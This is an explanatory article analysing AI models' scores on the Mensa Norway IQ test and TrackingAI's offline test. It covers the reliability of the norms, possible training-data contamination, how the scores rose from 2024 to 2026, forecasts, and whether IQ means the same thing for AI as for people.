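The larger problem is that the correct percentages come from the formula for the curve, not from a count of people who took the test. No such count can exist for scores such as 147 and 150, because Mensa Norway gives no person more than 145. Lott's extension assumes that the 34th and 35th correct answers are each worth another three points. That is a reasonable way to rank the models, but it is not based on human results.

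Scores up to 145 can in principle be set by counting how many people score that high in the norm sample, the group whose results set the scale, but the sample would have to be very large. A random sample of 1,000 people contains, on average, between one and two with an IQ above 145, and has about a one in four chance of containing none. A sample of 10,000 would contain 13 or 14 on average. With so few people at that level, one or two who were unusually lucky or tired could change which number of correct answers counts as 145.

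Psychologists who make tests acknowledge this limit. RIOT IQ's *What Does an IQ of 155 Mean* notes that even large norm samples contain only a handful of people near that level. RIOT IQ's *What Is the Highest Possible IQ* estimates that checking scores of 160 and above would take several hundred thousand people. RIOT IQ sells its own IQ test, so it benefits when readers distrust free ones, but anyone can check the arithmetic from the bell curve.

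Professional tests go higher than Mensa Norway's. The psychologist Russell Warne's *What Does an IQ of 165 Mean* gives 160 as the top score of both the WAIS-5 and the Stanford-Binet 5, two of the main tests that psychologists use with individual clients. These tests also use a wider range of tasks. The third edition of the WAIS, used on ChatGPT in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, has six verbal and five nonverbal subtests. Mensa Norway's home test has 35 puzzles of one kind and has to cover everyone from 85 upwards, so only the last few puzzles can be hard enough to separate people with an IQ of 140 from people with 145.

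### Who was in the norm sample?

A percentile also depends on the people in the norm sample. Mensa Norway gives 100 as the population average, but does not state on the test page whose results it used to set the scale. It collects anonymous results for statistics. If it used those results in the scoring, the norm sample included visitors to a Mensa website, who are not a random sample of the population.

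Such a sample can make scores too high or too low. According to RIOT IQ's *Why a Norm Sample Matters for IQ Test Accuracy* (2026), many online tests give nearly everyone more than 120 because they compare serious test-takers with an unsuitable group. A comparison group of unusually able visitors would instead make everyone else's scores too low.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* describes a survey by Spencer Greenberg's organisation, Clearer Thinking, that shows how large the effect can be. In the survey, 3,700 people took a set of cognitive tests that had no norms. Greenberg used their level of education to estimate how far the group was above the national average, and fitted a bell curve to their results. Paid online workers had an average IQ of 100. People who had found the survey through social media, many of them Greenberg's friends or friends of friends, averaged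 120. If he had assumed the second group was average, everyone's score would have been 20 points lower.

Old norms also make scores too high, because average performance rises over time (the Flynn effect). RIOT IQ puts the rise during the twentieth century at about three points per decade. Nagadon's post shows that the Mensa Norway test was already online in June 2021, so its norms may be at least five years old. At the twentieth-century rate, that would inflate a score by one or two points, a small correction compared with the others. The rise may not have continued at that rate.

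### How far up can anyone trust the scale?

The Clearer Thinking survey also tests high scores directly, though imperfectly. Some participants reported an IQ from an earlier test, averaging 131, but the same people averaged 114 on Greenberg's tests. The two sets of scores still ranked people fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.54 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none).

The correlation was 0.6 among people who reported scores below 140, but −0.02 among those who reported scores above 140, so someone who claimed 155 did no better on average than someone who claimed 142. Astral Codex Ten concluded that even official tests stop working somewhere between 130 and 140, and proposed treating every higher score as 135.

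That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Participants reported their own scores, and some had probably exaggerated or relied on a poor online test. Correlations also shrink when a group's scores fall within a narrow range, as scores above 140 do. Greenberg's tests may also have had a ceiling. But the pattern is what one would expect if norms are weak at the top, and it appeared at the level where the two leading models scored.

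Another reason to expect a person who scores 145 on a single test to score lower on a broader one is that a very high score usually reflects some luck or a particular talent for the task as well as general ability. The expected distance from 100 on the second test is the distance on the first multiplied by the correlation between the tests. Astral Codex Ten quotes a correlation of 0.8 to 0.85 between IQ tests and the SAT, the American university entrance exam. If Mensa Norway's puzzles correlated as strongly with a full IQ test, people who scored 145 on them would average 136 to 138 on the full test.

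Some writers try to avoid the problem of norms by counting real people. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a 2026 blog post, does this with mathematics competitions. About 7,000 young Americans a year qualify for the AIME, a contest for strong school mathematicians, out of some 4.1 million people born in the same year. That is about one in 600, which corresponds to an IQ of 144 on the bell curve. These qualifiers are known to exist, unlike the people implied by a score of 151. However, most of the 4.1 million never try to qualify, and some of them could. The true share of people with the ability is therefore higher than one in 600, and the equivalent IQ is lower than 144.

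For the models that tied in April, uncertainty about the norms affects the "99.9%" claim more than uncertainty about the puzzles does. If 33 correct answers do correspond to 145, a change of four points either way gives a range from 99.7% to 99.95%, which hardly alters the claim. If the scale is unreliable above 135, the score shows at most that about 99% of people would do worse. That would make the result as rare as one person in 100, rather than one in 740.

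## Had the models seen the questions in training?

The puzzles on the public test have been online since at least June 2021, and Mensa International has a copy on its site. Companies train language models on vast amounts of text and images from the internet, so most models in the April 2026 ranking had probably been trained on some of the questions. Researchers call the presence of test questions or answers in training data contamination. It is much less clear how much it raised the scores.

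Researchers turned to cognitive tests partly to avoid this problem. PsyPost explains that a high score on a legal or medical exam only proves that a model can recall information from its training. A puzzle made of abstract shapes should require reasoning, but it loses that advantage if its answer is in the training data.

### How training could raise a score

Answers and explanations in the training data would help a model, but the puzzles alone would not help much. People discuss popular online tests on forums and in videos, and a post might give both the answer and the rule, for example by saying that the missing shape in a certain puzzle is option C because the overlapping lines cancel out.

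The model also has to recognise the question, which is easier from the familiar pictures than from Lott's own descriptions. But the descriptions now give less protection than when he wrote them. Lott's *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) included detailed examples of them, so some had been online for two years by the time of the April ranking. TrackingAI's home page also links to a searchable database of AI answers. If the database covers the IQ test, newer models may have trained on older models' attempts, including the wrong ones.

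Models can also improve without contamination, by practising on similar puzzles. These are easy to make, and the World Economic Forum (2018) described a program by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that could generate unique matrix puzzles. Companies have a reason to use them because the rankings get attention. In November 2025 Elon Musk reshared a post about Grok-4's second place on TrackingAI with the comment "Not bad for now", according to International Business Times UK's *Grok-4 Hits 126 IQ and Challenges Gemini 3 Pro* (2025). His comment is not evidence that xAI trained Grok for the test.

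The worked puzzle with the turning arrows shows how memory differs from practice. A model that had memorised the answer would choose D. If row 3 began with arrows pointing left and up instead of right and down, the missing arrow would point right and the correct answer would be E, but the model would still choose D. A model that had practised on thousands of matrix puzzles would check whether the arrows turn and whether the shapes add up, and would probably get both versions right.

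Practising matrix puzzles builds a real skill, though perhaps a narrow one, whereas a memorised answer is useless outside the test. But practice also makes comparing models with people less fair, because few people have solved thousands of these puzzles before taking the test.

A correct explanation is some evidence that a model worked out its answer. The Deep Dive reported that o1 found and explained a subtle pattern in a difficult puzzle. But a model can memorise a posted explanation, just as it can memorise the letter of the correct answer.

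Near the top of the scale, two memorized answers are worth six points, which could change the ranking. If Grok-4.20 Expert Mode had memorized the answers to two puzzles it could not solve, its score without them would have been 139, below Gemini's 141.

### The offline test

Lott added a second, offline test to TrackingAI in September 2024 to find out whether o1's score of 120 came from memory. The test is a private set of puzzles, kept off the internet so that models cannot have trained on it. The Deep Dive wrote that Lott created the questions, but CryptoSlate called the set "curated", so he may not have made every puzzle himself.

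CryptoSlate reported that the offline test has 100 questions. That figure is uncertain, because the same article mistook the prompt for Lott's political questions for the IQ test's method. If the offline test has 100 questions, it is almost three times as long as the public test, and luck in the choice of puzzles would affect its scores about 40% less.

It is also unclear how Lott set the offline IQ scale. To put 100 at the human average, he would need to give the puzzles to a representative group of people or compare the puzzles' difficulty with that of a test that already has norms. CryptoSlate criticised the lack of information about how TrackingAI converts answers into IQs.

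In their conference paper *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, Jaš and Gams (2025) put the offline range at about 60 to 150. The best models in their data scored only about 125, so 150 is probably the top of the scale rather than a score any model achieved. Those limits are close to the 63.5 and 151 of Lott's extended public scale, so he may have used much the same conversion for both tests. That would be a reasonable shortcut, but the scores would be comparable only if the two sets of puzzles were equally hard.

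Outsiders cannot check whether they are, because the questions are secret. Outsiders also cannot look for ambiguous puzzles or mistakes in the answer key, as anyone can with the public test.

The questions are not completely secret, because Lott has to send them to the companies' computers to test their models, and a company that trains on its users' conversations could train on them. The company would not receive the correct answers, so this would compromise the test less than a public answer key would. According to CryptoSlate, TrackingAI acknowledges that indirect exposure remains possible and that models may have learned the general format.

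### Public and offline scores for the same model

A model that relied on memorised answers should do worse on puzzles it has never seen. Most of the known pairs of scores show such a drop.

| Model | Date | Public test | Offline test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | April 2025 | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| o1 Pro (text) | April 2025 | 122 | 107 | 15 |
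| o1 Pro (images) | April 2025 | 86 | 97 | −11 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| Grok-4 Expert Mode | about November 2025 | 136 | 126 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (text) | April 2026 | 133 | 130 | 3 |

CryptoSlate reported the five pairs from April 2025. The Grok-4 pair comes from a weaker source, an undated article by Sergey Diakov, although International Business Times UK gave the same 126 in November 2025 without specifying the test. Diakov called the offline test "brand-new", but Lott had been using an offline test for more than a year. If Lott had replaced the questions by then, Grok-4's 126 is not directly comparable with o3's 116.

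A simple calculation shows how much memory it would take to produce these gaps. Suppose that a model can solve a share *p* of the puzzles by reasoning, and remembers the answers to a share *m* of them, regardless of difficulty. Its expected share of correct answers is then:

> *m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*

On the extended scale, o3's score of 136 corresponds to 30 correct answers out of 35, and its offline score of 116 to about 23. If the offline score reflects its true ability, *p* is about 0.67 and *m* is 0.57, which means the model would have had to remember 20 of the 35 answers. The number is that high because the model could have solved most of those 20 puzzles anyway. If it remembered only answers to puzzles it couldn't solve, seven would have been enough. The true number could lie in between, since people are more likely to ask about the hard puzzles online.

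GPT-4o's pair of scores is the most suspicious. Its offline score was at the level of random guessing, if the two scales match, but its public score of 95 requires about 16 correct answers. A model that was otherwise guessing would need to remember about 13 answers to reach that total. GPT-4o may instead have solved the easy puzzles at the start of the public test and found none easy enough on the offline test.

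Memorised Mensa Norway answers also cannot explain Grok-4's offline score or o1's offline lead. Grok-4 reached 126 on puzzles that were not available online, far above both random guessing and the human average. What's brewing in AI reported that o1 kept its large lead over other models when Lott first used the offline test, although every model scored lower on it.

### What did the April leaders score offline?

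Offline scores for Grok-4.20 Expert Mode, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would be the most direct check on the April ranking. The reports that publicized the ranking gave only scores from the public test. CryptoSlate mentioned in its article on GPT-5.4 Pro that TrackingAI also had a "harder private offline test", but did not say how the model did on it.

If TrackingAI tested the three April leaders offline, later coverage implies that they scored at most 130. In July, *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, reported that GPT-5.6 was the first model to pass 130 on the offline test. *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, likewise reported that earlier leading models had all stalled at that level.

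Grok-4 Expert Mode had scored 126. The November ranking that listed this score put Gemini 3 Pro slightly ahead, so if it was the offline ranking, Gemini 3 Pro scored between 126 and 130. Their successors, Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, probably scored in the same range, unless they were worse. With differences that small, the three April leaders could be in any order.

If TrackingAI tested the two joint leaders offline, they therefore scored at least 15 points below their public score of 145. If the offline scores are more accurate, the April headlines made the models' results look at least 17 times rarer than they were.

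The formula for remembered answers gives a similarly wide range here. On the extended scale, a score of 130 equals 28 correct answers and 145 equals 33. To get from 130 to 145, a model would need to remember the answers to five puzzles it could not solve, or about 25 answers if which ones it remembered had nothing to do with difficulty.

### Does a gap prove contamination?

Harder puzzles alone should not produce a gap on a properly made IQ test. Everyone would get fewer of them right, so the test maker would award a higher IQ for the same number of correct answers. But if the offline puzzles are harder, as CryptoSlate wrote, and Lott converted correct answers to IQ the same way for both tests, every offline score is too low. Even a model that had never seen the public test would then score lower offline.

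Lott could test whether the scale explains the gap by giving both tests to a group of people who had seen neither. If they also scored 15 points lower on the offline test, the scale would be the cause. If they scored the same on both, the models' lower offline scores would be much stronger evidence that they had memorized the online questions, though the offline test might also contain more of the patterns that are hard for models.

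A difference in scale cannot explain everything in the table, because it should affect models of similar ability about equally. The public scores of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick were 11 points apart, yet GPT-4o dropped by 31 points and Llama 4 Maverick by only 9. Contamination could explain this if GPT-4o had memorised more answers. However, Llama 4 Maverick was newer, so the answers had more time to reach its training data.

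A model's score also depends on which puzzles it gets. For a model at o3's level, the difference between its scores on two equally hard sets of 35 puzzles has a standard deviation of about 10 points, or about 8 if one of the sets has 100 puzzles. Grok-4's drop of 10 points could therefore easily be luck, but a drop of 20, like o3's, is harder to explain that way.

o1 Pro's results with images fit neither memorised pictures nor harder offline puzzles, since it scored 11 points higher on the offline test. The offline pictures may simply have been clearer.

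### Has the gap disappeared?

The gap between the public and offline scores shrank from 20 points for o3 in April 2025 to 3 points for GPT-5.5 Pro's text version a year later. Most of the change came from the offline score, which rose from 116 to 130, while the public score fell from 136 to 133. The public test's ceiling of 151 can't explain the smaller gap, because 133 is well below it. Better reasoning is the most natural explanation, but practice on similar puzzles is another possibility.

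But GPT-5.5 Pro may be an exception. Its public text score probably came from only one or two runs and was unusually low for a model of its kind. GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 147 on text in December 2025. If no model before GPT-5.6 passed 130 offline, GPT-5.2 Pro's gap was at least 17 points, almost as large as o3's. The April leaders' gap of at least 15 points also suggests that the difference between the tests remained.

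GPT-5.5 Pro's image scores suggest the same thing. It scored 145 on the public images and at most 130 on the offline ones, a gap of at least 15 points, compared with 3 for text. A larger gap for images would be expected if the model recognised the public pictures but not Lott's descriptions of them. But poor descriptions or bad luck could also have lowered its public text score, making the text gap look too small.

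### Jaš and Gams's case for contamination

Jaš and Gams used TrackingAI's scores for models released between May 2024 and September 2025. They noticed that older models did relatively well on the public test, while very recent models had most of the best offline scores. They suggested that the older models had trained on information about the Mensa Norway questions, which would have helped them only on the public test.

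The April 2025 scores fit this pattern. GPT-4o was 41 points behind o3 on the public test and 52 points behind on the offline one. But the public test was online before any of these models existed, and newer models usually train on more recent data, so contamination should have helped the newer models at least as much as the older ones. Easy puzzles at the start of the public test explain the pattern just as well, because they give weak models a few points that a harder test would not.

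Jaš and Gams cited a faster rise in scores on the public test as a second sign of contamination, but their figures show little difference between the public and offline tests. The best public score rose from about 80 to 140 in 16 months, or 3.8 points a month, and the best offline score from about 70 to 125, or 3.4 points a month. They reported a rise of roughly 20 points on each test over the last six months of their data.

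The two arguments also conflict. If contamination had mainly helped older models, it would have raised the public scores at the start of the period and made the later increase smaller. Contamination would have made the public scores rise faster only if it had helped newer models more. The trends in the paper are weak evidence that some public scores are too high, though Jaš and Gams may well be right about that. They acknowledge that the private test is opaque.

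### Tests with new and altered puzzles

The offline test uses different questions, and their difficulty and the scale may differ too. Researchers who generate their own puzzles can control what changes. In the DeepMind experiment, researchers trained AI systems on generated matrix puzzles and tested them on new ones. Some new puzzles relied on the same features as the training puzzles, such as the number of shapes, and others relied on different features. The systems did much worse on the puzzles with different features.

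The systems had therefore learned more than individual answers, but less than a general ability to find rules. An offline test cannot distinguish this limited learning from a general ability if its puzzles use the same kinds of rule as those a model practised on. However, those systems trained specifically on matrix puzzles. Today's language models learn from far more varied material, so the result may not apply to them.

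Haznitrama and colleagues' 2026 experiment tested models closer to those in the ranking. GPT-5 solved just over half of the experiment's symbol puzzles, compared with the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Memorised Mensa Norway answers would not have helped with these puzzles, so the result supports the view that recent models can solve matrix puzzles without having memorised the answers.

Newer models have also done well on other unfamiliar tasks. In ARC-AGI-3, a model enters an interactive environment without instructions and has to work out both the goal and how the environment behaves. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Astra came out months after the April ranking, so its results do not show how much the leading models at the time relied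 on memory.

Lott could test for memorisation more directly by altering the public puzzles. The simplest change would be to reorder the answer options. If o3's extra 20 points came from memorised letters, its score would fall from 136 to about 116, while a model that worked out the answers would score about the same. A model might remember the correct shape instead of its letter, so he would also need to change some of the puzzles themselves, as in the example with the arrows. The altered test would be nearly as difficult as the original and could use the same scale, which would remove the two main alternative explanations for a drop.

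## How have the scores moved since 2024?

The highest score on the public test rose from just above 100 in March 2024 to 151, the test's maximum, by September 2026. The highest known offline score is 136, from July 2026. A dash in the table means that no score is known.

| Date | Model | Public test | Offline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | – |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | just above 100 | – |
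| September 2024 | o1 | about 120 | lower than public |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| September 2025 | Best models at the time | about 140 | about 125 |
| November 2025 | Grok-4 Expert Mode | 136 | 126 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 142 | about 130 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | – |
| Early April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | – |
| April 2026 | Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT-5.4 Pro (Vision) | 145 | – |
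| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (text) | 133 | 130 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 130 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | – | 136 |
| September 2026 | Two newer models | 151 | – |

Both Gemini 3 Pro scores come from Ullah's *Gemini 3 Pro Scores 142 on Mensa Norway IQ Test*. The article is undated, but it must predate GPT-5.2 Pro's 147, because Ullah called 142 the highest score of any system so far. The offline score also suggests that the November 2025 ranking in International Business Times UK, which put Grok-4 just behind Gemini 3 Pro, was based on the offline test.

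The July 2026 scores, which ETtoday reported, are the latest known from the offline test. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 came out after that.

### Are old and new scores comparable?

The early scores are based on two runs per model instead of up to seven. Lott simulated a million random guessers to test whether luck could explain them (*AIs ranked by IQ*). GPT-4 got 26 of 70 answers right over its two attempts, a score that only about one in 30,000 random guessers would match.

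A change in the puzzle descriptions or the scoring could have raised every model's score at once. Llama 4 Maverick is a useful check because Meta published its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can keep running the same model. It scored 106 on the public test in April 2025 and 107 in Analytics Vidhya's list that December, so the test probably did not get easier between those dates.

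GPT-4o's score rose from 95 to 109 over the same eight months. Companies can update the models they host without renaming them, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from updates and how much from luck.

The top score at any time also tends to be slightly too high, because the model in first place has often had a lucky run. If five equally good models each took the test once, and their scores typically varied by three points, the best score would be three or four points too high on average. More runs shrink this error, which may be why o3's score fell by three points between April and June 2025. The error is far too small to explain a rise of 50 points.

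### Models that reason before they answer

According to The Deep Dive, scores had barely risen for about half a year before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The model solved six or seven more of the public puzzles than Claude 3.

Earlier models could explain their answers, but usually did so briefly and seldom went back to correct a mistake. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) described the first o1 models as "specially trained to emulate reasoning", with extra time to write and refine their reasoning before answering. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems with known answers, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. The model can learn to break a problem into steps, check a result and start again when an approach fails.

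Matrix puzzles suit this way of working. A solver might guess that every row contains the same three shapes, find that row 2 breaks the rule, and look at the columns instead. Each check is easy, but a model that settles on an answer after a few sentences has little chance to try a second or third rule.

o3 took the same approach further. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, called it a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" in December 2024, in a comment that Willison (2024) quoted. Chollet was writing about ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. GPT-4o had scored 5% on it, and o3 scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computation, o3 reached 87.5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles for that test, so some of the gain may have come from practice. When o3 reached TrackingAI's public test four months later, it scored 14 points more than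 o1 Pro.

The versions of GPT-5.2 allow a closer comparison, because they belong to the same generation of models. Analytics Vidhya's list gives these public scores for December 2025:

| Version | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 126 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 141 | 111 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | 135 |

At three points per puzzle, the Thinking version solved about five more puzzles than the standard version when they were described in text, and Pro solved two more than Thinking. Longer reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the versions may also differ in their training.

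Standard models have also improved. The standard GPT-5.2 scored 126, which is higher than o1's score 15 months earlier and 41 points above GPT-4's. Those 41 points are two-thirds of the 62-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 Pro. Developers can train standard models on the written reasoning of stronger ones, so it is hard to separate this progress from improvements in longer reasoning.

### More computation for each answer

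Since late 2025, several top entries have been products that use extra computation. In its safety documentation, OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". This means the model works on several lines of reasoning at once.

A majority vote is a simple way to combine several attempts at a puzzle. Suppose a model solves a puzzle 70% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts and gives the answer that at least three agree on, it will be right about 84% of the time. The vote doesn't help with a puzzle on which the model usually makes the same mistake, because most attempts will agree on the wrong answer.

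This could be why Pro mode added 24 points to GPT-5.2's score with images but only six with text. A model may misread a picture differently each time, and a vote would remove many of those errors. But the Thinking version was also only ten points below the maximum on text, so it had less room to improve.

Some of the rise in the top score therefore comes from spending more on each answer. A company could move up the ranking by offering a more expensive mode of a model it already had.

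### Images and open models

Image scores improved most in the second half of 2025. The best image score rose 38 points in six months, from 97 in TrackingAI's June figures to GPT-5.2 Pro's 135 in December, while the best text score rose 14 points. By July 2026, the vision version of GPT-5.6 scored 136, the same as the text versions, even on the offline test.

Models whose weights are public also improved. In April 2025 the best of them, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 106, and CryptoSlate reported that most models under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and change them, scored between 60 and 90. In December Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 124, slightly above o1's score 15 months earlier. It trailed the leader by 23 points, compared with 30 for Llama in April.

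### Which model was first past 130?

A score of 130 is roughly Mensa's entry threshold, and news articles have announced more than one "first" at this level. o3 passed 130 on the public test in April 2025. Diakov later reported in *AI Models Hit 98th Percentile as New Offline Test Shows Mensa-Level Scores* that an AI had reached Mensa level offline for the first time. That article is undated and does not name the model, but the 98th percentile corresponds to an IQ of about 131.

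ETtoday and 凤凰网 reported that GPT-5.6 was the first model to score above 130 offline. Gemini 3 Pro and the text version of GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored about 130, so the claim is correct if neither scored above 130. Ullah's figure of "about 130" for Gemini is too vague to settle this.

Only some versions of GPT-5.6 scored above 130. Sol and Terra scored 136, but ETtoday put Luna Max between about 117 and 123, in the same range as Claude 4.8 Opus. 凤凰网 reported that only about 1% of people reach 130, but that percentage fits a score of 136 better.

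Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 all had offline scores of about 130, even though they come from three different companies. Several versions of GPT-5.6 then scored exactly 136. Some of these ties could be coincidence, especially if the newest models had taken the test only once or twice, but the models may also have failed on the same puzzles.

Those puzzles could be the hardest ones. They could also be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, in which case a model that reasoned correctly would lose points. The highest realistic score would then be lower than the official maximum of about 150. TrackingAI could check whether the leading models chose the same "wrong" option, which would be a reason to review the answer key.

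### Has progress sped up or slowed down?

The top score on the public test rose by 14 points in the year to April 2026, from o3's 136 to GPT-5.4 Pro's 150, compared with about 35 points in the previous 13 months. Progress in IQ points had therefore slowed, although CryptoSlate wrote that the jump from 136 to 150 "suggests acceleration rather than drift".

The number of mistakes, however, fell by about 70% in the first period, from 16 or 17 per run for Claude 3 to five for o3. It fell by more than 90% in the second, to about one mistake in every three runs for GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 150.

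IQ points are a poor measure of progress near the top because a model can't get more than 35 answers right. Suppose that a model's ratio of right to wrong answers doubles at regular intervals. On the extended scale, its score would rise like this:

| Right answers for each wrong one | Correct out of 35 | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 23.3 | 116 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 130 |
| 8 | 31.1 | 139 |
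| 16 | 32.9 | 145 |
| 32 | 33.9 | 148 |

The first doubling adds more than 17 points and the last adds only three, although the model improves by the same factor each time. The real scores fit this pattern fairly well. The ratio was about 1.1 for Claude 3, 2.5 for o1, 6 for o3 and 25 for GPT-5.2 Pro. It doubled about every five months until April 2025, then about every four months until December.

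The apparent speed-up at the end is weak evidence, however. One more mistake per run would have lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's ratio from 25 to 14, and a single memorised answer could make that much difference.

Score gains did slow on the offline test. The best score rose by 14 points between April and November 2025 but by only six in the following eight months. If the offline scale works like the public one, the ratio of right to wrong answers doubled from 2 to 4 in the first period and then rose only to 6. The best score, 136, is well below the official maximum, so that limit cannot explain the slowdown. Either progress on these puzzles really slowed, or flawed puzzles held the scores down.

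### Lott's forecast

When o1 came out, Lott predicted, "We should start seeing AIs breaking 140 IQ in 2026." This was a cautious forecast, because the best public score had risen by almost 20 points in six months and would have reached 140 by the spring of 2025 at that rate.

The forecast came true early on the public test, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 142 in late 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 147 that December. It had not come true on the offline test by July 2026, when the best score was four points short of 140. The Deep Dive did not specify which test Lott meant. It used both tests to put the best AI's IQ between 100 and 120, so the forecast could refer to either.

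### A straight line through the scores

Jaš and Gams made more precise forecasts in 2025. They fitted a straight line to the best scores on each test and extended it by a year.

| Date | Test | Projected score | Best known score by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Public | 160 | 150 |
| June 2026 | Offline | 140 | 130 |
| September 2026 | Public | 170 | 151 |
| September 2026 | Offline | 145 | 136 |

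The public forecasts could not have come true because the test has only 35 questions. On TrackingAI's scale, a score of 160 would take 38 correct answers and 170 would take 41. Jaš and Gams gave the range of the public scores as 85 to 145, but their forecast line continued past 145. They also calculated that 0.00015% of people, or about one in 650,000, would score above 170.

The line was also too steep. It started from a best score of about 80 in May 2024, although Claude 3 had passed 100 two months earlier. Jaš and Gams selected only models released from May onwards, which excluded Claude 3, the leader at the time. A line from Claude 3's score to the 140 reached in September 2025 would have risen by about 2.2 points a month instead of the projected 3.3. It would still have passed the maximum score of 151 in early 2026.

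A curve that flattens near 151 would have been better. If Jaš and Gams had projected the ratio of right to wrong answers, the forecast could have kept rising without ever implying more than 35 correct answers. But that forecast would have been hard to check, because by 2026 a very good model and an even better one differed by less than one puzzle per run.

The offline forecast was much more accurate. GPT-5.6 scored 136 about two weeks after the end of June, four points below the projected 140. The choice of puzzles could explain an error of that size.

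Some of this accuracy was luck, because the fitted line started too low and then rose too fast, and the two errors largely cancelled out. The line was at only about 114 in September 2025, when the best offline score was already 125. If Jaš and Gams had started from 125 and added 3.4 points a month, the rate at which the best score had been rising, they would have projected 159 for July 2026. The best score actually rose 11 points over those ten months, or about 1.1 a month.

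## Does an IQ score mean the same for an AI as for a person?

The best score on the public test rose by about 50 points between March 2024 and September 2026. Few people need matrix puzzles solved, so the rise matters mainly if models that improve at the puzzles also improve at other things. Psychologists have more than a century of evidence for such a link in people, but researchers have only recently started to look for one in AI models.

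### What a matrix score says about a person

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even quite different ones. People with strong verbal skills, for example, tend to have better memories and do better on spatial tasks. The average correlation between two such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024).

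Psychologists summarise these correlations with a general factor, *g*. They find it with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could explain why scores rise and fall together. In human data, *g* accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in test scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities, skills specific to one test, and luck.

These figures show how well one test score can predict another. If *g* accounts for 45% of the differences in scores on a typical test, the correlation between that test and *g* is the square root of 0.45, or 0.67. The expected distance from 100 again shrinks in proportion to the correlation, so the best guess for someone who scores 145 is a *g* of about 130 and a score of about 120 on a second typical test. The second guess is imprecise, since about a third of such people would score below 107 or above 134 on the second test.

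The general factor, *g*, is still useful. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews evidence that it predicts people's education, job performance and health. The general factors from separate sets of tests are also very similar, with correlations above 0.95.

Matrix tests have a reputation as the best single measure of general intelligence, or *g*. *Appropriate Parenting Style to Improve Offspring's Creativity*, a brain-imaging study, used Raven's matrices because they have "been reported to be the most strongly correlated with general intelligence". *Searching for G* (Garcia-Garzon, Abad and Garrido, 2019) found that the last 12 puzzles of one Raven's test measure essentially one thing. But it compared matrix puzzles only with each other, so it could not show how well they predict anything else.

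Gignac disputed the matrix test's reputation in a 2015 paper called *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence*. He found that arithmetic was consistently the strongest indicator of general intelligence, or *g*, in three broad sets of human tests. A matrix score is therefore good evidence of a person's general ability, but it also reflects a particular talent for matrices.

Psychologists disagree about why *g* exists. Spearman thought it was a kind of mental energy, and Arthur Jensen linked it to the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think *g* only summarizes the correlations between test scores and has no single cause. Different tests may use some of the same small mental processes, or abilities may help each other grow during childhood. Most of these explanations depend on brains or human development, so they give no reason to expect the same correlations in software.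 An AI model could also have shared processes if the same parts of its network help with many tasks, but researchers would have to show that this happens.

### A program that can only solve puzzles

Software can solve the puzzles in an IQ test without having any other ability. The systems that DeepMind trained on generated matrix puzzles could only pick the missing shape. With enough training on the right kinds of puzzle, a similar program might score 145 and still be unable to add two numbers or read a sentence. No person has that combination of abilities, so the makers of human tests never had to account for it.

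The psychologist Douglas Detterman made a similar point in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. As Ilić and Gignac recount, he argued that IBM had designed Watson for the quiz and that it would probably do badly on reasoning tasks. He proposed a two-level challenge using new IQ tests written by experts on human intelligence. At the first level, programmers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the second, the program could use only what it already had, and only success there would count as true intelligence.

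The leading models of April 2026 come closer to the second level than Watson did, because their developers built them for general use. But a program built only to solve puzzles could also score 145, so the evidence that a model is general has to come from its other work. A general model may also have trained on thousands of matrix puzzles, which makes the two harder to tell apart. François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data, and that a skilled model may still lack a general ability to reason.

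### The case against giving AI human tests

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) objects to the whole practice. It compares the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. TrackingAI's scale can produce a number of this kind, such as the IQ of 63.5 it gives to random guessing.

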